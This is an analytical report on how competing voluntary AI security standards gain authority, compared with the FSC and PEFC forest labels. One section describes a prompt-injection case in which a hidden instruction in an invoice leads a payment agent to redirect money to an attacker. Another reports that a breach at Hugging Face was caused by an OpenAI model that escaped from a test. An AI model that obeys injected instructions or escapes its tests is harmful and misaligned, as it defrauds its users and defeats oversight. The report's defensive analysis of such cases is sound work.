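# How competing voluntary AI security standards gain or lose authority

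## What is a voluntary AI security standard, and when does it have authority?

A voluntary standard is a written set of requirements or practices that is not legally binding by itself. Voluntary standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers, the format of web pages and the way factories keep their quality records. International standards organisations, government institutes, industry groups and AI companies now write them for AI too. Here, "AI security standard" covers both protecting AI systems from attack, theft and misuse and preventing a developer's own systems from causing serious harm. Specialists often reserve "security" for defence against attackers and call the rest "safety".

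Scholars speak of private governance when companies, associations or civil society groups make rules, check compliance and sanction violations, tasks that most people associate with the state. Anyone may ignore these rules, and companies do ignore many of them, but they treat a few as if they were mandatory. Both outcomes have occurred in forestry, finance and the internet, and companies are now sorting the AI standards of 2025 and 2026 in the same way.

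Standards professionals use the word "standard" more narrowly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reserves it for a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". *The International AI Standards Landscape*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes that definition and distinguishes such standards from the voluntary guidelines that government agencies publish on their own. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is one of those guidelines. This report counts both as voluntary standards because a company deciding what to follow may not care about the distinction.

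### Controls, processes and tests

Suppose a company wants to stop thieves from copying its AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model. A technical-controls standard would specify protections, such as encrypting the weights and limiting access to named staff. ISO/IEC 27090, on the security of AI systems, covers measures of this sort. A management standard would let the company choose its own protections but require it to make someone responsible for the problem, assess the risk of theft, record its decisions and check later whether they worked. ISO/IEC 42001 is of this type. A testing standard would specify how to check whether the protections work, including what testers may try and how they report the results. The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI includes two parts on red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

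Each type can fail in its own way. A list of controls becomes outdated as attackers learn new methods. A company can follow an exemplary process and still choose weak protections. A test shows only how a system withstood the attacks the testers thought of, on the day they tried them. NIST considers testing methods and security ready for standards now, but thinks test datasets and conformity assessment need more research. That may be partly why AI certification began with management processes.

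### From draft to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 came from SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint committee on information technology run by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies take part in such committees. ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard that December. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess and treat its AI risks, consider how its systems may affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

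The company largely decides how strict the standard is in practice. It sets the boundaries of the management system and the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It also writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies leaving others out. An annex supplies reference controls, but ISO/IEC say an organisation may not need all of them.

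ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with one. Private certifiers issue them. Certification is an outside body's statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the official vocabulary, which calls it a "third-party attestation", meaning that it comes from neither the company nor one of its customers.

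ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for certifiers that audit management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI (ISO, 2025). Its contents list includes conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, the length of audits, later surveillance, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates (ISO/IEC, 2025). It came nineteen months after the AI management standard for companies, and until then auditors had no AI-specific standard to follow.

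Accreditation is a higher body's confirmation that a certifier is competent. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits certifiers, and it ran a pilot programme for ISO/IEC 42001. It named seven certifiers in the first group, had twelve more in a second, and witnessed assessments in the UK, the US, China and India. The British Standards Institution (BSI) was the first to be accredited. BSI (2025) announced this on 17 November 2025, though the date usually given is January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported it. BMTA's notice also calls it the world's first accreditation for this standard, but BSI claimed only to be the first certifier accredited by UKAS, and said it held a Dutch accreditation as well. By March 2026, UKAS had accredited a second British certifier, ISOQAR, as Manufacturing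 Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which sits above the national accreditors, has run the arrangements for mutual recognition since 1 January 2026. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Even so, BSI (2026) added a third accreditation in March, from the American board ANAB, which suggests that buyers in each market still prefer an accreditor they know.

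Accreditation is optional rather than a licence, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it may still be reputable. BSI has spoken of a possible "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors, though it sells accredited audits itself.

An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tells a buyer that a competent outsider examined how the company manages AI, within stated boundaries, and found that it met the requirements, but not that the product is secure. CEPA, a policy research centre, says the certificates do not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hold certificates for only parts of their AI operations. Because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum level of risk, a developer whose own criteria tolerated a fair chance of model theft could in principle conform. Publicity tends to obscure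 these limits. BSI says certification demonstrates that a client's "AI systems are developed and managed responsibly, transparently, and ethically", while ISO/IEC say only that a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

### Authority, adoption and quality

A standard has authority when others follow it or rely on it because it is that standard, without judging each of its rules afresh. The idea comes from political theory. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, compared the Kyoto Protocol on climate change with private labels for goods such as timber, fish and coffee. Bernstein argues that an institution has meaningful authority only when people accept its decisions instead of evaluating each one themselves.

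Of two banks that buy AI software, one might ask its suppliers for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and make no further checks. At the other, staff might read the standard and write only nine of its requirements into their contracts. Both banks use the standard, but it has authority only for the first, because the second decides for itself which requirements to adopt.

Adoption, the use of a standard by its intended users, can therefore exist without authority. In research BSI published in October 2025, 26% of business leaders said their organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. BSI sells certificates, and its figure measures intentions as much as use. It also does not distinguish firms that deferred to ISO from firms that only found the text useful.

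A standard's authority is separate from its quality, which is how well following it reduces the harm in question. A weak standard may therefore have more authority than a strong one. Deference makes a weak standard more dangerous, because people who defer to it have stopped checking whether it works. Authority is also limited to particular subjects. Bernstein points out that legitimacy does not necessarily widen the scope of an institution's claim to authority, so a buyer's trust in ISO on management is no reason to trust a certificate on a model's safety.

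### Three grounds of legitimacy

States can fine and imprison, but Bernstein observes that coercion and inducements are often unavailable or costly in global governance. Black makes a similar point in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* about regulators without a legal mandate, who have to motivate people to change their behaviour, often with no state machinery to fall back on. These regulators depend on legitimacy, which is an audience's belief that a body is entitled to set the rules. Their authority shows in how that audience behaves. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) distinguished three grounds for the belief.

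A standard has pragmatic legitimacy when its audience supports it out of self-interest. A software firm with cautious corporate customers, for example, supports ISO/IEC 42001 because the certificate helps it sell. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, pointed to another practical benefit, telling CEPA that standards gave the company structure for managing AI risk, data security and privacy. Such support is likely to last as long as the benefit does.

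A standards body has moral legitimacy when its audience thinks that it or its rules are right, whether or not they gain by them. A campaign group with nothing to sell might back a safety standard for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because it believes these companies owe the public protection. Fair procedure can also earn approval, because people who had a say may accept a result they would not have chosen. NIST reports repeated calls for a very wide range of stakeholders in AI standards work, and its Zero Drafts project collects public comments on early drafts before NIST submits them to formal standards bodies.

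A standard has cognitive legitimacy when its audience takes it for granted. ISO/IEC 42001 began with an advantage here because it shares clause numbers, titles and core terms with ISO's other management standards. A purchasing officer who has asked for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, for years can add 42001 to the form without being asked why. CEPA already calls it "AI's first global trust mark", but that is a commentator's opinion and doesn't show that buyers ask for the standard out of habit.

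In practice the grounds overlap. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, treats them as tools of analysis and adds a fourth, conformity with regulation. It mentions the certification contests of the early motor industry, which at once justified the new business, made it familiar and advertised the winners. It also distinguishes habitual acceptance from approval after a deliberate review. Shoppers may trust an old food company without thinking about it, while government inspectors examine it regularly. Passing inspection leaves the company less secure than unexamined trust would. Accredited certification combines the two attitudes, because UKAS examines BSI so that buyers don't have to.

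The demands also vary by field. Bernstein asks why private schemes that set social and environmental rules face stricter democratic requirements than economic ones. AI security probably falls into both categories. Engineers may accept a test method because they trust its designers' expertise, but a rule about catastrophic harm affects people who never bought the product.

### Signs of authority

Beliefs are hard to observe, so evidence of a standard's authority has to come from conduct. One sign is that companies use the standard when nobody forces them to. CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Adoption is strong evidence when a company would lose little by refusing, but weak evidence when one large customer requires the certificate before it will buy. Companies also adopt standards for convenience, so voluntary use alone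 cannot establish authority.

Reliance by third parties, such as buyers, insurers and lenders, comes closer to the definition. A third party relies on a standard only when it stops doing something as a result, for example when an insurer accepts a certificate in place of its own inspection. Lenders can also spread a standard to companies that had no part in it. Black describes the Equator Principles, a set of sustainable development principles that many banks required borrowers to follow when lending for dams, pipelines and similar projects. When Black wrote, in 2008, no single organisation was responsible for issuing or interpreting them.

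The remaining sign of authority is reference in law, where a legislature, regulator or court names the standard or attaches a legal advantage to following it. A standard can have official status without such a reference. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without modification. The European edition requires national standards bodies to withdraw conflicting national standards by September 2026, but it places no duty on companies. A reference in law shows that lawmakers rely on a standard, but it also makes companies' compliance weaker evidence of the standard's authority, because compliance no longer shows whether they would have followed the standard without legal pressure.

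### Why companies accept costly rules

Nobody defers to a new standard yet, so an early adopter pays for staff time and auditors without knowing whether anyone will care. The best-documented reason to pay is access to buyers. A certificate gives what CEPA calls "nervous corporate customers" evidence that an outsider has examined the vendor, and one audit can answer the same question from many of them. CEPA notes that large companies can absorb overlapping audits, while small vendors may struggle. An expensive standard can therefore suit the firms best able to afford it.

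A certificate can improve a careful developer's reputation when buyers cannot otherwise tell it from a careless one, but it does little if careless developers can easily get it too. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want strict auditors, while careless ones have a reason to want lax auditors.

Companies may also hope that a credible voluntary standard will persuade legislators to hold off, or to copy the standard when they do act. The EU has postponed some of its most demanding duties for high-risk AI to 2027 and 2028, Britain relies on existing regulators, and CEPA finds companies turning to ISO and IEC in the absence of clear government rules. These conditions are consistent with this motive, but they are evidence only that standards are filling a gap in regulation, not that companies adopted them to prolong it.

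Developers also share risk. An accident at one can bring distrust and new laws down on all of them, so each benefits when its rivals are careful. Industry codes such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care, which Black mentions, can serve this shared interest. But because the industry's reputation is shared, each member is tempted to let the others pay for precautions while it still enjoys the benefits. A standard that depends on this motive needs a way to catch and penalise companies that sign up and do not comply. Withdrawing a certificate penalises a company only if customers, insurers or regulators would notice.

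## Which AI security standards compete, and who writes them?

Customers can notice a missing certificate only if they know which standards to ask about, which was hard by late 2026. In August, Zenity (2026) counted 18 initiatives on AI security and found that at least six efforts had started since April. Seven of the 18 were working on the security of agents, which are AI systems that, with little supervision, carry out tasks such as paying invoices or changing software. Zenity saw no coordination between most of the seven and thought they would probably produce incompatible standards.

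Zenity sells security for agents, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists it as a partner in the Open Secure AI Alliance, one of the seven bodies Zenity counted. The bodies' own documents support the count only in part. The Coalition for Secure AI, the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST have each published a paper on identifying agents and limiting what they may do. The Open Secure AI Alliance has gathered its members' tools for this purpose, but in September its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed only one draft, on sharing incident reports. The count also omits AIUC-1, a commercial standard for agents.

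The larger figure includes projects that set no standards, such as Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses AI to find software vulnerabilities, and Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse for them. Zenity placed only six of the 18 projects in its category for shared frameworks, benchmarks and controls, so the number of rival standards is well below 18.

### Formal bodies and government institutes

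ISO and IEC divide AI security between SC 42, the subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, and SC 27, the information security subcommittee responsible for ISO/IEC 27090. Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Companies have no vote, so they must persuade their national committees. The procedure usually takes years, and NIST lists "trailing the technology" among the ways AI standards differ from others.

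EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), is more concrete than ISO/IEC 42001. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The British government published the original as a code of practice in January 2025, and ETSI turned it into a technical specification that spring and a European Standard by January 2026. Its thirteen principles cover a system from design to disposal. For example, they require developers to track their models and data, secure their supply chain and test before release, and they require operators to monitor how the system behaves. ETSI's members, many of them companies, write the drafts, and national standards organisations vote on the final text. ETSI issues no certificates. The standard is separate from the harmonised standards that CEN and CENELEC are preparing for the EU's AI Act, so following it brings no presumption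 of conformity with that law.

NIST takes public comment on its guidelines but decides their content itself. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 groups advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank might use "map" to work out whom a loan-scoring system could harm, and "measure" to find out how often it makes mistakes. Nobody certifies companies against the framework, but other standards cite it, and NIST publishes tables, called crosswalks, that match parts of the framework to requirements in other documents.

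The draft Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. ThreatCluster's *NIST Launches Initiative for AI Agent Identity Standards* mentions online working sessions to refine the profile. NIST's newest effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, began on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) suggested it might become the most consequential federal initiative yet for autonomous AI. The initiative's first documents were two consultations, one on agent security and one on agent identity, which set no requirements.

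### Consortia and communities

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes guidance under the rules of OASIS, a consortium that has long written software standards. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were among its founders in 2024. Anyone may propose text after signing a licence agreement, but few people can approve it. Under the governance rules that CoSAI (2024) adopted and later revised, each premier or founding sponsor may appoint one member of the technical steering committee. People from outside the sponsors get at most one seat per working group, but at least two in all. The committee and the governing board review a finished paper for five days. The committee then votes, and the board has three to five days to reach consensus.

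OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2021) gave one vote to each sponsor that appointed a board member, and reserved at least one more for an expert chosen from the contributors. Sponsorship therefore buys a vote, though no company can hold two on the steering committee. CoSAI can publish guidance within weeks of finishing a draft, much faster than ISO, but most of the companies that approve the guidance sell the products it covers.

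OWASP is a non-profit community of software security specialists that relies on volunteers. It is best known for lists of the ten most serious risks in a given kind of software, and it has published one for applications built on language models and another for agents. These lists do not set requirements, but OWASP may be moving towards setting them, because it also has a working group on an "Agent Control Standard". The RAI Institute, a non-profit that runs a certification programme, joined the group in October 2026.

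The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a more prescriptive standard, the AI Controls Matrix, which contains 243 control objectives. Companies can publish their own assessments in the association's registry or hire an outside auditor.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, tests models instead of companies. Its AILuminate benchmark uses thousands of prompts about twelve kinds of hazard, and MLCommons keeps some of them secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass. The benchmark mostly measures safety, so a model with an excellent grade could still be easy to steal.

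The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes reports on managing severe risks from the most capable models. Its advice concerns its own members, and it does not certify any of them. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be another industry body in this area.

Some new texts only look like competitors. *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* (Poireault, 2026) describes a charter from CREST, a body for security testing firms. The charter covers how these firms should use AI in their own work, so it is of little use to a developer trying to protect a model.

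### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for securing software and agents. Anyone can inspect, run and change open tools. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that Microsoft, IBM and Cisco had joined and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not. Eight days later, the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The list counts some companies and their subsidiaries as separate members, such as IBM and Red Hat, or Microsoft and GitHub.

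Opposition to open models doesn't seem to explain why Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all stayed out of the alliance, though all three mainly sell closed models, whose weights they keep to themselves. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had just signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models, while Anthropic had not. Zenity writes that the alliance "excludes" the three, but the alliance's website invites any company to join.

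On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) quoted the organisations' description of a "neutral home". The move gave Nvidia's rivals less reason to fear its control, but The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* found that OpenAI and Anthropic were still missing. The alliance's purpose isn't neutral even with a neutral host, since Nvidia asked regulators at the launch to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A company that sells closed models may not want to endorse that.

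The alliance's one draft, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is a proposal for learning from failures. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first version. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses, SAFE would notify anyone affected, and analysts would look for recurring failures and could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. The Linux Foundation compares this with NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation and says that SAFE is not meant for blame or enforcement. ISO/IEC are separately working on a common data format for AI incident reports, with NIST as editor. SAFE could use that format, but if it invented its own, a company might have to report the same incident twice.

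### Commercial certification

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor examines the company's controls, and at least every quarter testers try to make the agent misbehave. This process tests the product more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. The start-up earns more when more companies want the certificate, which could tempt it to make the standard easier to meet. Insurance might reduce that temptation, since insurers that trusted a weak certificate would pay more claims.

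| Body | Main texts | Who approves them | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | 42001 on management; 27090 on security | National standards bodies | Private certifiers, for 42001 |
| ETSI | EN 304 223, baseline security requirements | National standards organisations | No certificate from ETSI |
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework; draft Cyber AI Profile | NIST, after public comment | Nobody |
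| CoSAI | Guidance papers, including one on agent identity | Sponsors' representatives and a few others | Nobody |
| OWASP | Lists of the main risks | Volunteer project leaders | Nobody |
| Cloud Security Alliance | AI Controls Matrix | The association, with volunteer working groups | The company itself or an outside auditor |
| MLCommons | AILuminate benchmark | Members' working groups | MLCommons, which tests models |
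| Frontier Model Forum | Reports on severe risks | Member developers | Nobody |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | SAFE, a draft on incident sharing | Open; the draft proposes independent governance | Nobody |
| AIUC | AIUC-1, safeguards for agents | The company | Outside auditors and testers |

Outside checks on companies are rare. Zenity found only two or three initiatives working on certification and compliance, and concluded that most AI safety governance relies on companies' own reports.

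### One problem, several answers: what may an agent do?

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. An attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent changes a supplier's bank details and sends the money to the attacker. Several programs share the account the agent used, so investigators cannot tell which one acted or on whose orders. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes a failure much like this one and says that ordinary identity systems, built for employees and fairly static software, do not prevent it.

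CoSAI would first give the agent its own identity. The agent would have a few permissions in its own name and borrow others from the employee it was working for, with both names visible in the records. If it passed part of the job to a second agent, the borrowed permissions could shrink but never exceed the employee's. The payment system would check the permissions even if an earlier system had already done so. Afterwards, the company would have to be able to reconstruct which agents existed, what each was allowed to do and what it did.

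CoSAI marks requirements with a capitalised "MUST" and recommendations with "SHOULD", as is customary in technical standards. It requires a separate identity but only recommends short-lived credentials, which limit what a thief can do with a stolen one, and human approval of irreversible actions. A company could therefore meet every requirement while its agent made large payments without human approval. CoSAI does ask companies to match controls to risk. An agent that answers public questions needs little more than narrow permissions and basic records, while one that handles money should get the full set of controls, including human oversight.

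In August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance argued that established protocols for logging in and granting access, such as OAuth, are inadequate where many agents work together, and that agents need a purpose-built system. Its design uses decentralised identifiers, which no single company issues or controls, along with cryptographic credentials and a new directory for finding agents. CoSAI instead wants companies to keep their existing identity systems, including OAuth, and extend them.

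The two approaches compete because a choice on one side affects the other. If a supplier's agent presents a decentralised credential and the buyer's system accepts only OAuth tokens, the two companies cannot do business until someone builds a translator. The approaches are closer than the papers' language suggests, though. CoSAI lists decentralised identifiers among the options for riskier agents, and it agrees that a single login at the start of a session is not enough. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the older systems should remain primary.

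NIST has not taken a side. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be fixed or change with the task, and how companies should issue and revoke agents' keys. CoSAI's paper, published a few weeks later, answers many of these questions, but not always clearly. Its opening summary proposes a short-lived identity for each agent, while a later passage recommends one that lasts for the agent's whole life. This may mean a lasting identity with short-lived credentials, but companies have to infer that.

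NIST received more than 600 responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November, still described NIST's demonstration project as planned. In the meantime, companies deploying agents have had to use other texts or their own judgement. If the project goes ahead, it could help settle the dispute by showing which designs work with products that companies already own.

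Other texts and software complement CoSAI's text by serving different purposes, so a company could use them all together. OWASP's list for agents includes the abuse of identities and privileges, which shows a company why the problem matters. ISO/IEC 42001 makes someone responsible for it, and an AIUC-1 audit can test whether the safeguards hold. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance contribute software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for instance, works on SPIFFE, which gives programs verifiable identities and which CoSAI recommends for riskier agents. Amazon contributes Cedar, a language for writing permission rules. Red Hat founded a project that, as NVIDIA describes it, turns requirements from sources such as NIST, OWASP and the EU's AI Act into limits on a running agent.

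Standards groups duplicate each other most in their general advice. CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance both explain at length why older identity systems fail, then recommend layered checks and policies that adapt while an agent is running. This overlap wastes some of the time of security teams that read both, but it does not stop two agents from working together.

Zenity's warning about incompatible standards therefore applies much more to protocols and credentials than to lists of risks or management rules. Even there, the seven bodies it counted may not make the final decisions, because the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth, is not one of them. Zenity proposes only that an industry group track who is working on what and point out duplication early, without writing standards itself.

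### Why bodies multiply

In 2022, Auld, Casovan and colleagues studied the private bodies then writing ethical standards for AI and described three pathways in their dealings with states. Companies or campaigners who "oppose and fend off" use private rules to keep governments from intervening. Those who "engage and push" develop rules that they want states to adopt. Those who "lead and inspire" try out something new and offer it as a blueprint for later reforms. Auld and colleagues found that "engage and push" prevailed. The RAI Institute, which employed two of the four authors, gives its own work on a certification programme as an example of that pathway, so the authors were not disinterested.

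All three motives can lead people to found a new body instead of joining an existing one. A company that wants to fend off a law needs an organisation whose message it can shape. A company that wants its rules adopted has to finish them before its rivals finish theirs, and Auld and colleagues note that the first standards may keep their lead because later choices build on them. Someone with an unusual idea may find that no existing body will take it up.

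The Open Secure AI Alliance fits all three pathways. Nvidia used the launch to argue against blanket restrictions on open models, an attempt to fend off states. It also asked governments to invest in shared tools for defence, and SAFE offers a blueprint for incident reporting that legislators could copy. The pathways therefore seem to describe individual actions better than organisations. CoSAI is mostly on the "engage and push" pathway, though its route to governments is indirect. OASIS lets its projects turn suitable texts into OASIS Standards and then submit them to ISO, IEC or the International Telecommunication Union, which states recognise.

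The theory works less well where a state acted first. Britain wrote the code that became ETSI's standard, and NIST started its agent initiative itself. In both cases a government was trying to influence standards bodies and companies, the reverse of what the three pathways describe.

Auld and colleagues also expected the number of private bodies to keep growing, and named three sources of instability: changing demand for governance, events that focus attention, and localisation, in which countries or industries develop rules to suit their own circumstances. The events of 2026 support this prediction but do not establish that these causes mattered more than others.

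Growing demand has already produced overlapping channels for sharing information. The US government ordered the creation of an "AI-ISAC", a centre where companies would exchange warnings about threats to AI, but it has not opened. A non-profit with the same name was already operating, and Zenity reports that the information technology industry's existing centre called a new one unnecessary duplication. SAFE would add another channel for some of the same reports.

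The clearest focusing event was a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), the company tried to investigate with closed AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. OpenAI then revealed that the attacker was one of its own models, which had escaped from a test. Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance within days and presented the breach as proof that defenders need open tools, without mentioning OpenAI's part in it. It is unlikely that more than 35 companies agreed to join in so short a time, so the breach more likely strengthened the case for the alliance than caused it.

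Standards are being localised by industry and by country. The RAI Institute says that many organisations it has worked with want rules for their own industry because general ones miss their regulatory needs. In August 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, made AI risk the top priority of an alliance of companies in banking, energy, water and transport. In China, companies and research institutes draft the rules on agents for the country's standards committee, TC260. Zenity found no meaningful channel between that work and other governments' efforts, so a company selling agents in both China and the West may have to satisfy two sets of rules.

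Membership takes few resources, which probably helps new bodies survive. Zenity found Google and Microsoft each in ten of the 18 initiatives and Anthropic in eight, though some of these entries rest on weaker evidence or on working groups within larger projects. For companies of this size, joining is an easy way to keep a say in whichever standard wins. A new body can recruit them without drawing them away from an older one, so neither has to merge or close for lack of members.

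## How did rival forest labels compete for support?

Forest owners can also join more than one scheme, and rival forest labels have coexisted for more than 25 years. The two with worldwide reach are the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups and their allies founded in 1993, and the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which forest owners and the timber industry founded in 1999. Both set rules for managing forests, rely on outside auditors, and let companies label wood and paper from forests that pass.

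After governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, activists turned to the market instead. Gulbrandsen, who studied the labels in Norway and Sweden, describes forest certification as perhaps the most advanced case of market-driven environmental rule-making.

### How FSC makes rules and tracks wood

FSC's founders wanted timber companies to take part without being able to take over. Each member joins an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has, and those votes are split equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones. Timber companies therefore can't increase the economic chamber's share of the vote by signing up hundreds of new members. In the AI consortium CoSAI, by contrast, corporate sponsors appoint most of the people who approve its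 guidance.

FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 1,200 members in over 90 countries, who elect the board and vote on motions. Before their General Assembly in October 2025, they debated 49 motions, of which 36 reached a vote and 16 passed. This process is slow, but it gives members who lose a vote a reason to accept the result, because they had a fair share of the votes. In Suchman's terms, the process is a source of moral legitimacy.

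A wood product needs two kinds of certificate to carry a label. The forest manager gets one for the forest, and each company that later owns and processes the wood needs another for its "chain of custody", the record of where the wood came from and went. Suppose a Swedish forest supplies a sawmill, which supplies a furniture factory in Poland. The sawmill must keep certified wood apart from other wood, or account for the mixture by an approved method, and state on its invoices what it is selling. The factory checks the sawmill's certificate, keeps the same records and labels the finished table. A shop that only sells the table needs no certificate. If the sawmill gives up its certificate, the factory can no longer label tables made from the sawmill's boards, even if the trees come from the same forest.

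Auditors see one company at a time, so a dishonest trader could try to sell more certified wood than it bought. FSC checks transactions in supply chains that it considers risky. In 2025 its members voted to evaluate a digital system that would track the volumes every certificate holder buys and sells.

The chain of custody also lets buyers put pressure on companies they have never dealt with. If a retailer insists on FSC tables, the factory has a reason to insist on FSC boards, and the sawmill has a reason to look for FSC forests.

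### The industry's answer

American forest companies responded first. In the mid-1990s their trade association, the American Forest & Paper Association, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) and later made compliance a condition of membership. At first, companies reported their progress to the association that wrote the rules. *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2003) cites a 1999 press release in which the Sierra Club, an environmental group, warned of a "green scam". It also cites the association's announcement a year later that a board drawn from several interest groups would manage SFI.

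In Europe, families with small forests were the main opponents. An audit costs a family with thirty hectares far more per hectare than a paper company with a million, and many owners resented rules from a body in which they had little influence. PEFC describes its founding as a response to "smallholders' requirements".

PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its benchmark, which leaves much of the detail to people in each country. It could therefore grow by adding whole schemes at once. It endorsed SFI in 2005, and by December 2025 SFI accounted for about 145 million of PEFC's 296 million hectares, according to PEFC (2026).

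PEFC has never had comparable support from campaigners. Most of the international stakeholder members listed in PEFC's annual review (2026) are timber and paper companies, such as Weyerhaeuser and Stora Enso, or their associations. A federation of building and wood workers' unions is also a member, but PEFC is still encouraging environmental and social groups to join.

### Converting, conforming and informing

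*Governing Through Markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) is the best-known explanation of how these schemes gained support. It compares how FSC competed with industry and landowner schemes in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden.

Its argument begins with the labels' lack of state power. No law required a sawmill to follow FSC's rules, so FSC could govern only companies that agreed to them. That agreement had to come from audiences along the supply chain. *Hard Choices, Soft Law*, which draws on the same research, lists these audiences as forest owners and managers, makers of forest products, and the companies that buy those products. Governments have an indirect role, because any private scheme operates against the background of their existing laws.

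Each audience judges a label by its own interests and values. A forest owner may ask what the audit costs, and a retailer may ask whether the label will keep protesters away from its shops. Environmental groups want to know whether it protects forests. A label can therefore have a lot of authority with retailers and hardly any with owners.

When an audience does not support a scheme, the scheme's backers have three strategies. Cashore and colleagues call them converting, conforming and informing.

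A forest label converts an audience by changing what that audience sees as its interest, while keeping the label's rules the same. A sawmill that considers FSC too expensive may change its mind when its largest customer will buy only FSC-certified wood.

Conforming means changing the scheme to suit the audience. In Britain, many landowners objected to FSC's early draft rules. The government's Forestry Commission then helped landowners, timber companies and environmental groups negotiate a national standard, which FSC accepted in 1999 as a basis for its own certificates.

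Informing means telling people about a scheme they would support if they knew more about it. It might work with the managers of a community forest that already meets the rules, or with a retailer that wants to end a boycott and has never heard of the label. It is the cheapest strategy, but it can do little to win over people who understand the scheme and dislike it.

A scheme that conforms to win new supporters risks losing the ones it already has. If FSC had relaxed its rules enough to please most American forest companies, environmental groups might have stopped recommending it, and retailers would then have had less reason to ask for it. FSC therefore relied heavily on converting. SFI and PEFC conformed to producers' wishes from the start, but buyers doubted schemes that producers controlled. SFI broadened its board and moved to outside audits to try to win those buyers over, though these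 changes did not necessarily make its forestry rules as strict as FSC's.

### Campaigns against retailers

FSC could win over producers only if buyers demanded its label. Few shoppers ask where a plank comes from, so they were unlikely to demand the label in large numbers. Environmental groups concentrated on large retailers instead.

After activists in Britain protested outside home improvement stores over tropical timber, the conservation group WWF organised a buyers' group in 1991. Its members, including the home improvement chain B&Q, promised to buy wood only from well-managed forests. But they had no reliable way to tell which forests were well managed until FSC offered one in 1993.

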